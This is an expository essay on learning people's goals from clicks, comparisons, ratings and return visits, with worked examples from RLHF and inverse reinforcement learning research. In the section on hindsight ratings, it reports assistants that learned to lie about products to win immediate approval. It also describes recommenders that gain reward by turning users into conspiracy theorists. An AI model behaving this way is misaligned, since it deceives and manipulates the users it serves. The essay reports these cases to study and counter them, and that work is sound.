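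An assistant can sometimes help without choosing between the planner and the procrastinator. If it makes writing the paper slightly less tedious, reducing its disutility from 1 to 0.85, Alice's value for working today rises to 0.45 and her value for working tomorrow to 0.44. She then chooses to start on the first day, and both the planner and the procrastinator are better off.

Bob's case can't be resolved this way, because he would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. Steinhardt and Evans say that an assistant doesn't impose its values on him by not offering him cigarettes unprompted. That seems right, because he loses little without such offers even if he does value smoking. It is much less clear what the assistant should do when Bob asks it to order a packet. Refusing would require confidence that he doesn't value smoking, which his behaviour cannot provide.

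## Learning from clicks, comparisons and ratings given in the moment

Alice made her choices over nine days, but recommender systems and AI assistants mostly learn from much briefer signals, such as a click on a video, a choice between two clips of a robot, or a rating at the end of a chat. Such a signal can still contain evidence about a distant goal, but how much depends on whether the person had that goal in mind when she gave it.

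### Comparing two short clips

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In one common form, people watch two short clips and say which they prefer. The designer wants a reward function for the whole task, which may last far longer than a clip.

Most methods assume that people compare the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within each clip. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the clips, the probability that someone prefers the first is

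$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2)}}$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are their partial returns. This is the Boltzmann rule applied to clips instead of actions.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. They replace the partial return with regret, which measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

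$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\Sigma + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the largest total reward available from state $s$ onwards. The last term does the same job as the end-state value in a short observation window. People then tend to prefer the clip with less regret, by the same formula as before.

Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step it takes and starts 20 steps from its goal.

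| Clip | Partial return | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps towards the goal | −5 | −20 | −15 | 0 |
| Five steps away from it | −5 | −20 | −25 | 10 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose between these clips at random. The regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip with probability 0.99995, which is much closer to how most of us would choose.

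When outcomes depend partly on luck, the regret model scores each action by its expected result rather than its actual one. It therefore counts buying a lottery ticket as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins, whereas the partial-return model would favour that clip.

The choice of model also affects what a learner can infer from unlimited data. If people compared partial returns, adding 2 to the reward for every step would not change their choice between any two clips of equal length. But the robot would then gain 1 per step instead of losing 1, so its best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare regret instead, unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips are enough to determine which policies are best.

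### Testing the two models on people

Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a van around a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for most moves. Each person practised, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained.

The regret model predicted their answers better. Its average log loss on comparisons not used to fit it was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to assigning probabilities of roughly 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 to the answers people gave, so neither model predicted individual answers well. When the difference in partial return between two clips was held fixed, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more.

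Both models learned to drive nearly optimally from about 180 comparisons or more. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model succeeded more often. The partial-return model's results also depended on a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers collected solely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it did worse than a van that moved at random.

The participants knew the rewards and had practised the route, so they could tell how promising a van's final position was. A student would find it much harder to tell which of two evenings leaves her better placed for a career. Her answer depends on her forecast, and a learner that uses the regret model will treat any error in the forecast as part of what she wants.

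Even perfect forecasts would not show whether the student likes studying, because potential shaping leaves the regret of every clip unchanged. Changing the question could help, as Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the wording of the interface can influence which kind of judgement people give. If the student in the three-state example is asked which evening was more pleasant in itself, she should compare −1 for studying with 0 for resting. If she is asked which was the better use of her time, studying beats resting by 1.7. The difference between the two comparisons, 2.7, is the discounted value of being prepared for the exam. This only works if people can distinguish the two questions.

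### Mistaking advice for reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The learner then infers the advantage of each action, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, and treats it as the reward. For the robot, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, although the true reward for each is −1.

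Treating advantages as rewards is surprisingly harmless if the learner gets the advantages exactly right. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so a planner that maximises the total still chooses the best actions, whatever the discount factor. This may explain why a poor model of human judgement has worked well in practice. But the learned function only shows which actions are best in one environment, not what someone values.

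However, a small inaccuracy can be serious. If all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to every advantage fits the comparisons equally well. With a constant of 1.5, a step towards the goal is worth 1.5 and a step away is worth −0.5. The robot gains 1 each time it steps back and forward again, so it keeps doing this and never reaches the goal.

Part of the remedy is to include clips that continue after the robot has reached the goal, with a reward of 0 for each step it spends there. A clip in which the robot arrives after three steps and then waits for two has no regret, and neither does a clip of five steps towards the goal from further away. People should be indifferent between them, so if a step towards the goal is worth $c$, then $3c = 5c$ and $c$ must be 0. In the experiments, adding such clips moved the best action's value closer to 0 in most states, but not all the way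 to 0.

The remaining errors can make a system seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason. Knox and colleagues predicted which it would do from whether the advantages along a loop back to the same state added up to a positive or negative number. Treating the advantages as rewards changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, 73 of them in the predicted direction.

Their argument also applies to language models. In the fine-tuning methods they describe, raters compare single replies, and the assistant learns to maximise the score of each reply without considering later turns. Under the partial-return model, this assumes that nothing after the reply matters. Under the regret model, the rater has already taken the rest of the conversation into account, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. That justification holds only if raters can foresee what a reply will lead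 to.

### Why long sessions are ambiguous

A person who compares clips has at least been asked for a judgement, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may continue without making one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a user to a guest who finishes a bowl of crisps that she wishes the host would take away. A host who refills the bowl wrongly assumes that she wants more crisps because she ate the first ones.

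Their model concerns a platform that sincerely wants to benefit its users but sees only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2, as in Peysakhovich's model, and system 2's preferences count as her real ones. A visit proceeds as follows:

1. While she still wants to be there, each item is worth $\bar v$ to her on average. After each item, her interest continues with probability $q$.
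2. Every item also costs her $W$, the value of what she could have been doing instead.
3. With probability $p$, an item hooks system 1 and she takes the next one automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay.

She therefore wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and then stays for another $p/(1-p)$ because she is hooked. If she visits at all, the expected length of her session and its net value to her are

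$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The extra items make the session longer but less valuable. Suppose $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$, and a platform tries two changes to its feed.

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Items that hold her real interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
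| Items that are harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |

The platform sees sessions grow from five items to nine in both cases. If it goes further in the second direction and raises $p$ above 0.83, a visit has negative value and system 2 stops her from visiting. So sessions are longest, and the platform's data look best, just before she quits.

Items that are hard to resist can also be good. If $\bar v$ rises with $p$, so that $\bar v = 2 + p$, the value of a session climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at $p = 0.55$, then falls to 0 at about $p = 0.9$. Meanwhile, sessions lengthen from 5 items to more than 14. A platform that raised $p$ to lengthen sessions would at first make them more valuable, but it could not tell from session length when their value had started to fall.

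Clicks and value can differ for reasons other than impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* treats them separately even for a user who always picks the better of two recommended items. Her choice shows which item she prefers, but not whether either was worth much to her.

### Extra evidence about a session

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of other data. A platform could ask some users how worthwhile a session was and compare their answers with the session's length. In the table's second feed, every extra item adds 1 to the value of a session. In the third, sessions average a net value of 1 whatever their length, so a survey would show no relationship between length and value. If $p$ is higher than $q$, value falls with length among the longest sessions.

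The platform could also ask how long people had wanted to stay. Users of the third feed would say five items, and the platform knows they stayed for nine. The difference of four gives $p/(1-p) = 4$, so $p = 0.8$. But the platform should not try to minimise unwanted time, since driving everyone away would reduce it to zero.

When a feed suggests a break, system 2 has a chance to take over. If many people leave at that point, impulse was probably keeping them there. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the feed may have become harder to leave and less worthwhile.

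All of this assumes a simplified user who has no habits that build up over time and knows roughly what a visit will be worth before she starts. It also assumes that the items' average qualities stay the same throughout. The surveys also record a judgement made straight after the session, which may be too early for someone watching lectures to prepare for a later exam.

### Inferring value from return visits

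Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer which items have lasting value for a user from when she returns to the platform and what it showed her on each visit. They assume that an impulsive pull fades quickly, whereas a worthwhile session increases her chance of returning for a longer period afterwards.

Their model is a temporal point process, which describes events that occur at random times. It belongs to a type called a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. The user's rate of visits at time $t$ is

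$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[\alpha^1_{t'}\beta^1 e^{-\beta^1 (t-t')} + \alpha^2_{t'}\beta^2 e^{-\beta^2 (t-t')}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is her usual rate and the sum runs over her past visits. The superscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two systems, not powers. Each $\alpha$ is the average number of further visits that a session directly triggers through its system, and each $\beta$ is the speed at which that effect fades.

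The simulations mostly used $\beta^1 = 4$ and $\beta^2 = 1$. With time measured in days, a purely gripping session with an $\alpha$ of 0.4 would raise her rate by 1.6 visits a day at first, but by only 0.03 visits a day after one day. A purely worthwhile session with the same $\alpha$ would raise it by 0.4 at first and still by 0.15 after one day. Each session would trigger 0.4 extra visits on average, so we could tell them apart by the timing of the visits but not by their number.

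The learner then relates each $\alpha$ to the items in that session. Every item has a known list of features, and the user has two unknown lists of weights, one for what holds her attention and one for what she values. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data determine both lists, under assumptions that could fail in several ways.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The two effects fade at different speeds, and the slower one reflects value | A compulsive habit can bring someone back for years |
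| What the platform shows does not depend on when she visited before | A feed may respond to a long absence with its most gripping items |
| Her sessions cover every combination of features that matters | A recommender that shows her only football learns nothing about her interest in science |
| The contents stay the same over at least one short interval | A feed may refresh every time she opens it |
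| The features are known and affect her return through a known formula | Two lectures with the same description may differ greatly in quality |
| Her usual rate of visits is constant | Exams, holidays or a new job may change it |

Even when its conditions hold, the proof shows only that there is a fast effect and a slow one. Interpreting the slow effect as value is a separate assumption. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction from their model, so it would probably treat the decades that Bob, the smoker, spends returning to the tobacconist as a sign of value. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, but this may not hold for every person or service.

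Users may also stop returning because they have achieved their goal. A student who uses a revision app until she passes her exam has no reason to open it again, so the model may underestimate its value to her. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* describes another complication, in which heavy use reduces interest. Someone may then return less often to something she values because she has used it too much.

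Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on data simulated from their own model. Recommending items by the inferred value weights gave the simulated user the highest value possible. Recommending by the sum of both sets of weights, which stood in for engagement, gave about half that value, even when the two sets were only slightly opposed. When both effects faded at the same speed, the inferred weights were badly wrong.

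The amount of data required is another obstacle. The test of different fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. A person who visited ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling similar users, but pooling can hide differences between their goals, as it did with the two towns of students.

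### Rating advice before and after its consequences

Ratings of AI assistants have a different weakness. A user who rates a chat as soon as it ends makes a deliberate judgement, but often she has not yet seen the results of the advice. Her rating then depends on what she expects to happen, and the assistant has just influenced those expectations.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define two values for the same conversation:

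$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[U(s)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s)\right]$$

$U(s)$ is the reward she can expect from then on if the world is in state $s$. $b$ is her belief after the conversation, and $P$ comes from a world model, a system that simulates what would happen. An assistant can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or by making her too optimistic. The hindsight value removes the incentive to make her too optimistic, as long as $P$ does not depend on what the assistant said.

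To test this, Liang and colleagues built three advice tasks, about shopping, restaurants and courses. In each conversation, the assistant saw a table listing the prices and eight features of three options, and the user had to ask about them. She then chose one option or none. Her utility was 0 if she chose nothing and −1 if her choice didn't meet her requirement. If it did, her utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, she scored 0.8 if she paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800.

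Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television and none of the three available has an 8K screen. If the assistant tells her so, her utility is 0. If it claims that the cheapest one is 8K, she buys it expecting a utility of 1 and gets −1. At the end of the chat, the lie therefore seems better than the truth by 1, but it proves worse by 1 once she turns on the television. In one reported example, an assistant trained on immediate ratings made this kind of false claim about two of the three options, while one trained with hindsight said that none was suitable.

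A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the users, their decisions, the outcomes and the ratings used for training. The assistants were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons, 1,000 validation comparisons and 1,200 test examples. The simulated user judged the service before learning the outcome in the comparison group, but in the hindsight group she first learned something about the outcome, such as whether her purchase met her requirement.

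With immediate feedback on the shopping task, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell and eventually became negative. With hindsight training, both rose and utility ended above zero. The effect extended to tests of truthfulness, where hindsight training improved the original model and training on immediate ratings made it worse. In Liang and colleagues' online study with human participants, hindsight training also improved both utility and satisfaction.

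These results clearly show how immediate ratings can reward false optimism, but the models were small and already old in 2025, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants. The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, since the world model only had to look up whether a television had an 8K screen, whereas no table lists whether a course will lead to a good career.

Errors in the world model can still matter even if the assistant cannot influence them. If the simulation overrates a particular brand, training will reward the assistant for recommending it. Such errors are likely to be larger for outcomes further in the future, so simulating next year is a much weaker substitute for experience than simulating tonight's dinner.

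### Rewarding a reply for where the conversation goes

A reply can also matter because of the turns that follow it. *CollabLLM* gives each reply a multiturn-aware reward, which is the expected quality of the whole conversation after that reply:

$$\text{MR} = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid t)}\left[R^*(t + f \mid g)\right]$$

Here $t$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $f$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's overall goal. The function $R^*$ scores a complete conversation by how well it served that goal. *CollabLLM* estimates the average score by simulating continuations, then fine-tunes the model to produce replies that lead to better ones. The reward is similar to a Q-value.

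Suppose a student asks for a revision plan without saying which of three exams it is for. If the assistant guesses, it is right a third of the time, and the conversation then scores 1. When it is wrong, she has to correct it and the conversation scores 0.4, so guessing scores 0.6 on average. If the assistant asks which exam she means, the extra turn lowers the score by 0.1 but the plan is right, so the conversation scores 0.9. A rater who saw only the first reply might well prefer the guess, since it looks like a finished plan.

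The simulated student has to behave like a real one. If she answers every question patiently, training will reward an assistant for asking too many. The formula also takes $g$ as given, so the method teaches an assistant to pursue a known goal over several turns but does not infer the goal. A score for the conversation does not reflect the exam result unless the designer of $R^*$ finds a way to include it, as Liang and colleagues did with purchases.

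### Choosing a signal for a goal

The right signal depends mainly on when the benefit arrives and whether the person can foresee it.

| What the designer wants to learn or improve | Suitable signal | When it is likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How to carry out a task whose progress people can recognise | Comparisons of clips, with the regret model | The raters cannot tell which clip ends in a better position |
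| What someone enjoys or dislikes along the way | Comparisons that ask only about the experience itself | She lets the eventual result affect her answer |
| What she will click next | Clicks and session length | The designer treats the prediction as a measure of benefit |
| Which continuing service is worthwhile for her | The timing of return visits, checked against surveys | She returns out of compulsion, or leaves because the service succeeded |
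| Which advice leads to good decisions | Ratings given after the outcome, or after a realistic simulation | The outcome is too distant or complicated to simulate |
| How to help with a known goal over several turns | A score for the whole conversation | The simulated user is unrealistic, or the real benefit comes after the chat |

For the student's revision app, session length is a poor signal, and return visits are useful only until the exam. Ratings she gives after her results come out are closer to what she wants from the app, but they arrive once a year and depend on her teachers, her health and the questions on the paper. During term, a teacher's comparisons would probably be more useful than the student's ratings after each session, because the teacher has seen which kinds of preparation worked for earlier students.

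## Testing whether the timescales can be separated

A learner that infers goals, subgoals and actions separately assumes that their timescales can be separated, and its designer needs a way to tell when that assumption is false. A model can predict almost everything a person does and still be wrong about her goal, so the usual check, which measures how well the model predicts behaviour, can miss the problem.

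### Why predictive accuracy is a poor test

In Steinhardt and Evans's example of a person with 99 boring days before a goal on day 100, the model that assumes she enjoys boredom is right 99% of the time. Many designers prefer the log score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened, so a confident mistake costs a lot. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to each boring day and 0.01 to what she does on the last day. Its log score is

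$$99\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01 = -0.99 - 4.61 = -5.60$$

To beat this score, a model that includes her goal has to give her actions a geometric mean probability of about 0.946 a day. If it gives 0.99 to every day, including the last, it scores −1.0 and easily beats the boredom model. But if it includes the right goal and wrongly predicts that she will take one day off in ten, it gives 0.9 to each day and scores −10.5. A learner that started with equal odds would then favour the boredom model by about 140 to 1. The required average rises with the length of the plan, reaching 0.985 for 999 boring days and one payoff.

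One objection is that a person's goal affects the details of what she does. A student preparing for an exam skips chapters that aren't on the syllabus, whereas one who reads for pleasure has no reason to skip them. A model with the right goal can predict such details and gain a little on every ordinary day. If it gained 0.05 a day, it would gain 4.95 over 99 days, just enough to make up for its mistake about the days off.

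Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable but reply with a precedent from language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the models best at predicting the next word treated text as a simple sequence. Models with explicit trees did worse or never caught on. Tree structure improved predictions only in uncommon sentences with long or nested dependencies.

Later language models have weakened this reply. Current models are based on transformer networks, which predict text far better than the old sequence models, partly because they use words from much earlier in the text. Ignoring long-range structure therefore no longer gives the best score. However, nobody builds a grammar into these networks, so a hand-made model of the underlying mechanism can still lose to a general-purpose predictor.

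A large predictor trained on long records of behaviour would probably pick up many of the details that reveal a goal. But many behaviour logs, unlike most texts, leave out the ending, which here is the exam. The predictor would also not provide a reward function. Its knowledge of her goal would be mixed with its knowledge of her habits and beliefs, and a good log score would not mean that it had separated them.

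Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrating on getting those right. In their example, these are the predictions for day 100 and for any day on which the agent could take a shortcut to the goal. Which predictions matter in other cases depends on how the separation of the timescales might fail.

### Goals that change too soon

A person may change her goal before the learner has gathered enough evidence to infer it. Suppose each evening of observing a student adds 0.05 to the natural log-odds of one goal over another. The learner then needs 3/0.05 = 60 evenings to reach log-odds of 3, or about 20 to 1. If the student changes her goal with probability 1/30 each evening, she has only a 13% chance of keeping the same one for 60 evenings.

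Watching for longer does not solve this problem. Each evening, the learner has to allow for the possibility that she has just changed her mind, which pulls the odds back towards even. If there are two goals, and she switches between them with probability $h$ per evening, the odds $x$ stop rising when one more evening of evidence only makes up for that pull:

$$x = e^{0.05}\,\frac{(1-h)x + h}{(1-h) + hx}$$

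With $h = 1/30$, the odds never exceed about 2 to 1, even if every evening favours the same goal. With $h = 1/300$, the limit is about 15 to 1. For the odds to reach 20 to 1, her goals must last more than about 390 evenings on average.

A learner that assumes a fixed goal grows more confident without limit. If she changes her goal after 60 evenings, it needs another 60 to get back to even odds. A simple test is to fit the two halves of her record separately. If her goal has changed, different goals will fit the two halves, each much better than any single goal fits the whole. But the exam may have taken place between the halves, which could produce the same result, so the designer should first check that the model includes any such change in her circumstances.

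Letting the reward function vary over time makes rewards more ambiguous. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the ambiguity can then arise at every time step, and proposes reducing it with assumptions such as that the reward function switches as rarely as possible. This is sensible, but if a learner assumes that switches are rare, finding few of them does not confirm that the person's goals are stable.

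### Evidence from mice

Much of the evidence for models with changing goals comes from animals. In one experiment, mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten were thirsty and could find water at the end of one passage. Another ten were not thirsty and had no water port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, modelled a mouse's reward for being in place $s$ at time $t$ as a changing mixture:

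$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a goal map that assigns a reward to every place, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight of that map at time $t$. The weights change by small random steps. In a simulated grid of 25 places and 50 time steps, a separate reward for each place and time would require 1,250 numbers, while two goal maps and their weights require only 150. The method recovered the true maps and weights in this simulation. For the thirsty mice, it inferred one map with a reward at the water port and another with a reward at the entrance, which was their home.

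Ashwood and colleagues assumed that thirst, hunger and fatigue change slowly compared with individual decisions. The smooth weights they inferred are therefore not independent evidence that the timescales are separate.

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) assumed instead that a mouse pursues one goal at a time and switches abruptly between goals. Their algorithm estimates how likely each goal is at each moment, refits each goal's reward function with more weight on the moments when that goal is likely, and repeats both steps. For the thirsty mice, the researchers chose a model with two goals. The mice mostly headed for the water at first and later returned to the entrance, seldom looking for water again once they had turned back.

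Zhu and colleagues' switching model predicted held-out behaviour better than the model with drifting weights, and they conclude that goals probably change in steps. However, in their simulated test, their method was already better when both models had only one fixed goal, so part of its advantage comes from how it solves the IRL problem rather than from switching. Comparing abrupt and gradual change with the same solver would be more convincing.

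A model can predict behaviour well even when a goal it infers changes about as quickly as the actions. For the mice that were not thirsty, the model inferred that they alternated between exploring and being tired, and that an exploring mouse was more likely to switch at the next step than to keep exploring. Exploring therefore lasted less than two steps on average, which is too short to be a slower timescale than that of the actions. The model still predicted behaviour better than its rival.

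The same study modelled mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which worked at a time. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters supported either two or three strategies. Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically, so the number of goals was partly the researchers' choice.

These studies show that a learner can detect changes of goal when the same animal repeatedly pursues the same few goals. In the labyrinth, each mouse made over a hundred trips in one night, and the thirsty mice could reach the water during the recording. People rarely repeat long-term choices, such as choosing a career, nearly as often.

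### Actions that change the goal

The three-level model lets a person's goal influence her actions but doesn't let her actions influence her goal, which is often wrong. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a mouse's next goal depend on its location, and its rewards depend on the last few places it visited. A mouse still near the water port has probably just had a drink, so it is likely to want something else. They report that this model outperformed models without history on both simulated and real animals.

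People's short-term actions can change their long-term goals. Suppose a student starts reading journal articles to improve her exam result and finds that she would like to do research. If her goal has a 1/300 chance of changing on an ordinary evening and a 1/20 chance on an evening spent reading articles, the chance that it changes over 14 evenings of reading is 51%. A learner that assumes a constant rate of 1/300 per evening would estimate this chance at 5%.

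Achieving a goal can also end the desire for it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him averse to being one. A learner could infer his ambition correctly and still be wrong about what he will want once he has achieved it.

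If changes of goal cluster after particular actions or events, the timescales may not be separable. A designer can test for this by checking whether a model in which recent actions affect how often goals change predicts new people's records better than a model with a constant rate. Better predictions would not prove that the actions caused the changes, because students already drifting towards research may choose to read more articles. If a department assigned students to reading groups by lottery, comparing the groups would give much better evidence.

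### Means that become ends

Someone who takes up running to lose weight may come to love running. The reward for running then changes, even if the long-term goal stays the same.

In the earlier example, the student has $\beta = 1$, and an evening of study has an immediate reward of −1 and adds 2 to the value of her exam result. Studying is therefore worth 1 more than resting, and she studies on 73% of evenings. By the end of term, she may have come to enjoy studying, so that its immediate reward is 1. If she still cares as much about the result, studying is now worth 3 more than resting and she studies on 95% of evenings. But if she has also stopped caring about the result, the difference is still 1. Her behaviour is then the same all term, and it doesn't reveal the change until something removes the need to study.

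We can detect a change in a student's reasons for studying by removing her need to study at more than one point in the term. Suppose a friend gives her notes early in the term that make further study of one topic unnecessary, then does the same for another topic near the end. If she studies the first topic with probability 0.27 after getting the notes, and the second with probability 0.73, studying has become an end in itself. Removing the need only at the end of term would correctly show that she enjoys studying, but the reward learner might wrongly conclude that she always had.

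Habit could produce the same result, because a habitual student would also carry on with the second topic. Noisy neighbours would help to distinguish habit from enjoyment. If noise lowers the reward of studying by 1, a student who studies only because she enjoys it studies on 50% of noisy evenings, while a purely habitual student still studies on 73% of them.

### False beliefs that look like different goals

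People act on what they think will happen. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want its side effects. They also mention that an IRL system might see a person repeatedly forget her passwords and infer that she likes resetting them.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer such beliefs. They replace the real transition function with $\hat T$, the person's own idea of what her actions lead to:

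$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value she expects from state $s'$ onwards. The learner first observes her on tasks with known $R$ and looks for the $\hat T$ that makes her actions most probable under the Boltzmann rule. It then keeps $\hat T$ fixed and infers her rewards on new tasks. One known task is not enough, because the learner could explain anything she did on it by assuming she believes every action leads straight to the goal.

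In a simulated grid, ordinary IRL failed to infer the rewards of users with false beliefs, while the method with known tasks succeeded. A method that tried to infer beliefs and rewards together, without known tasks, did better than chance but much worse than the method with them.

Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The system then replaced each command with one whose effect under the real physics would match what the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

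This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs. They may have known how fast the game was but been unable to react in time. Reddy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people who know the real dynamics may still plan with a simplified version. The experiment with people also didn't test whether the method could infer an unknown reward function.

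False beliefs probably make long-term goals harder to infer than short-term ones. Someone who misjudges the speed of a spacecraft finds out within seconds, but a student who has misread the syllabus may study the wrong topic all term and discover her mistake in the exam, after the observation window has closed. A reward-learning model that interprets her actions using the real syllabus will infer that she loves the topic.

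The simplest test is to tell the student that the topic isn't on the syllabus. If she was studying it for the exam, the probability that she works on it falls from 0.73 to 0.27 once she knows this, whereas a student who enjoys the topic carries on as before. Existing records can also provide evidence if they show a sudden change in her behavior after she received new information, with no change in her real circumstances. Unlike many experiments, this one benefits the student, provided that the information is correct and she believes it.

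### Preferences that the learner changes

A system that acts on its inferences can change the person it is learning about. Carroll and colleagues represent this with a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is everything about the person's state of mind that affects her judgements. The transition function covers both the world and the person:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

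The action $a_t$ is now the system's, not the person's. In one example, a recommender can show a user conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at 100. A system that adds up the ratings he gives at each step gets a higher total by converting him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

A shorter horizon does not always reduce a system's incentive to influence people. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but makes users lose trust in later recommendations, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead does not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive.

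This kind of influence is hard to detect from predictive accuracy because it can improve accuracy. If a recommender treats everyone as a conspiracy theorist and turns some of its users into conspiracy theorists, its predictions get better. Retraining on new data doesn't necessarily reveal the problem, since the converted users now sincerely ask for conspiracy content.

Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing someone's reward function if its actions make the reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. A designer can approximate this comparison by randomly assigning some users to a neutral version of the service and comparing how the two groups' inferred goals change over several months. If users' goals change only in the group with the active system, the system is the likely cause. The comparison could still miss some influence, because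 the neutral version has effects of its own and users in different groups may talk to one another.

Even a perfect comparison would not show whether the influence was bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe a harmful change or a welcome one, depending on the situation it represents. For example, a tutor who gets a student interested in mathematics changes the student's reward function, and the student may be glad of it.

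### What behaviour and simplicity cannot settle

All the tests so far assume something about how a person's goals produce her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why we can't infer this as well by choosing the simplest explanation that fits her actions.

They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of a person's biases. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's policy, and they assume that the learner knows $\pi$ completely. For any reward function at all, some planner makes it fit. Three pairs always do:

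| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the rewards are | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and acts out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, at every moment |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always chooses the worst option |

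A preference for simple explanations does little to exclude these pairs, although none of them is a sensible account of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for the pair we would consider correct needs only a few extra lines to output the policy $\pi$, and a few more to turn $\pi$ into any of the pairs in the table. The absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify when and how strongly each bias affects the person.

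We also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that plans for the negative of whatever reward function it is given. Then $-p$ with the rewards $-R$ produces the same behaviour as $p$ with $R$, and describing the reversal takes very little extra code. For example, a student who wants to pass and plans well behaves the same as one who wants to fail but plans as if they wanted to pass.

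Observing more environments can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but it does not remove this one. The proof depends on a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program. But they would already have to know the correct pair to choose that language.

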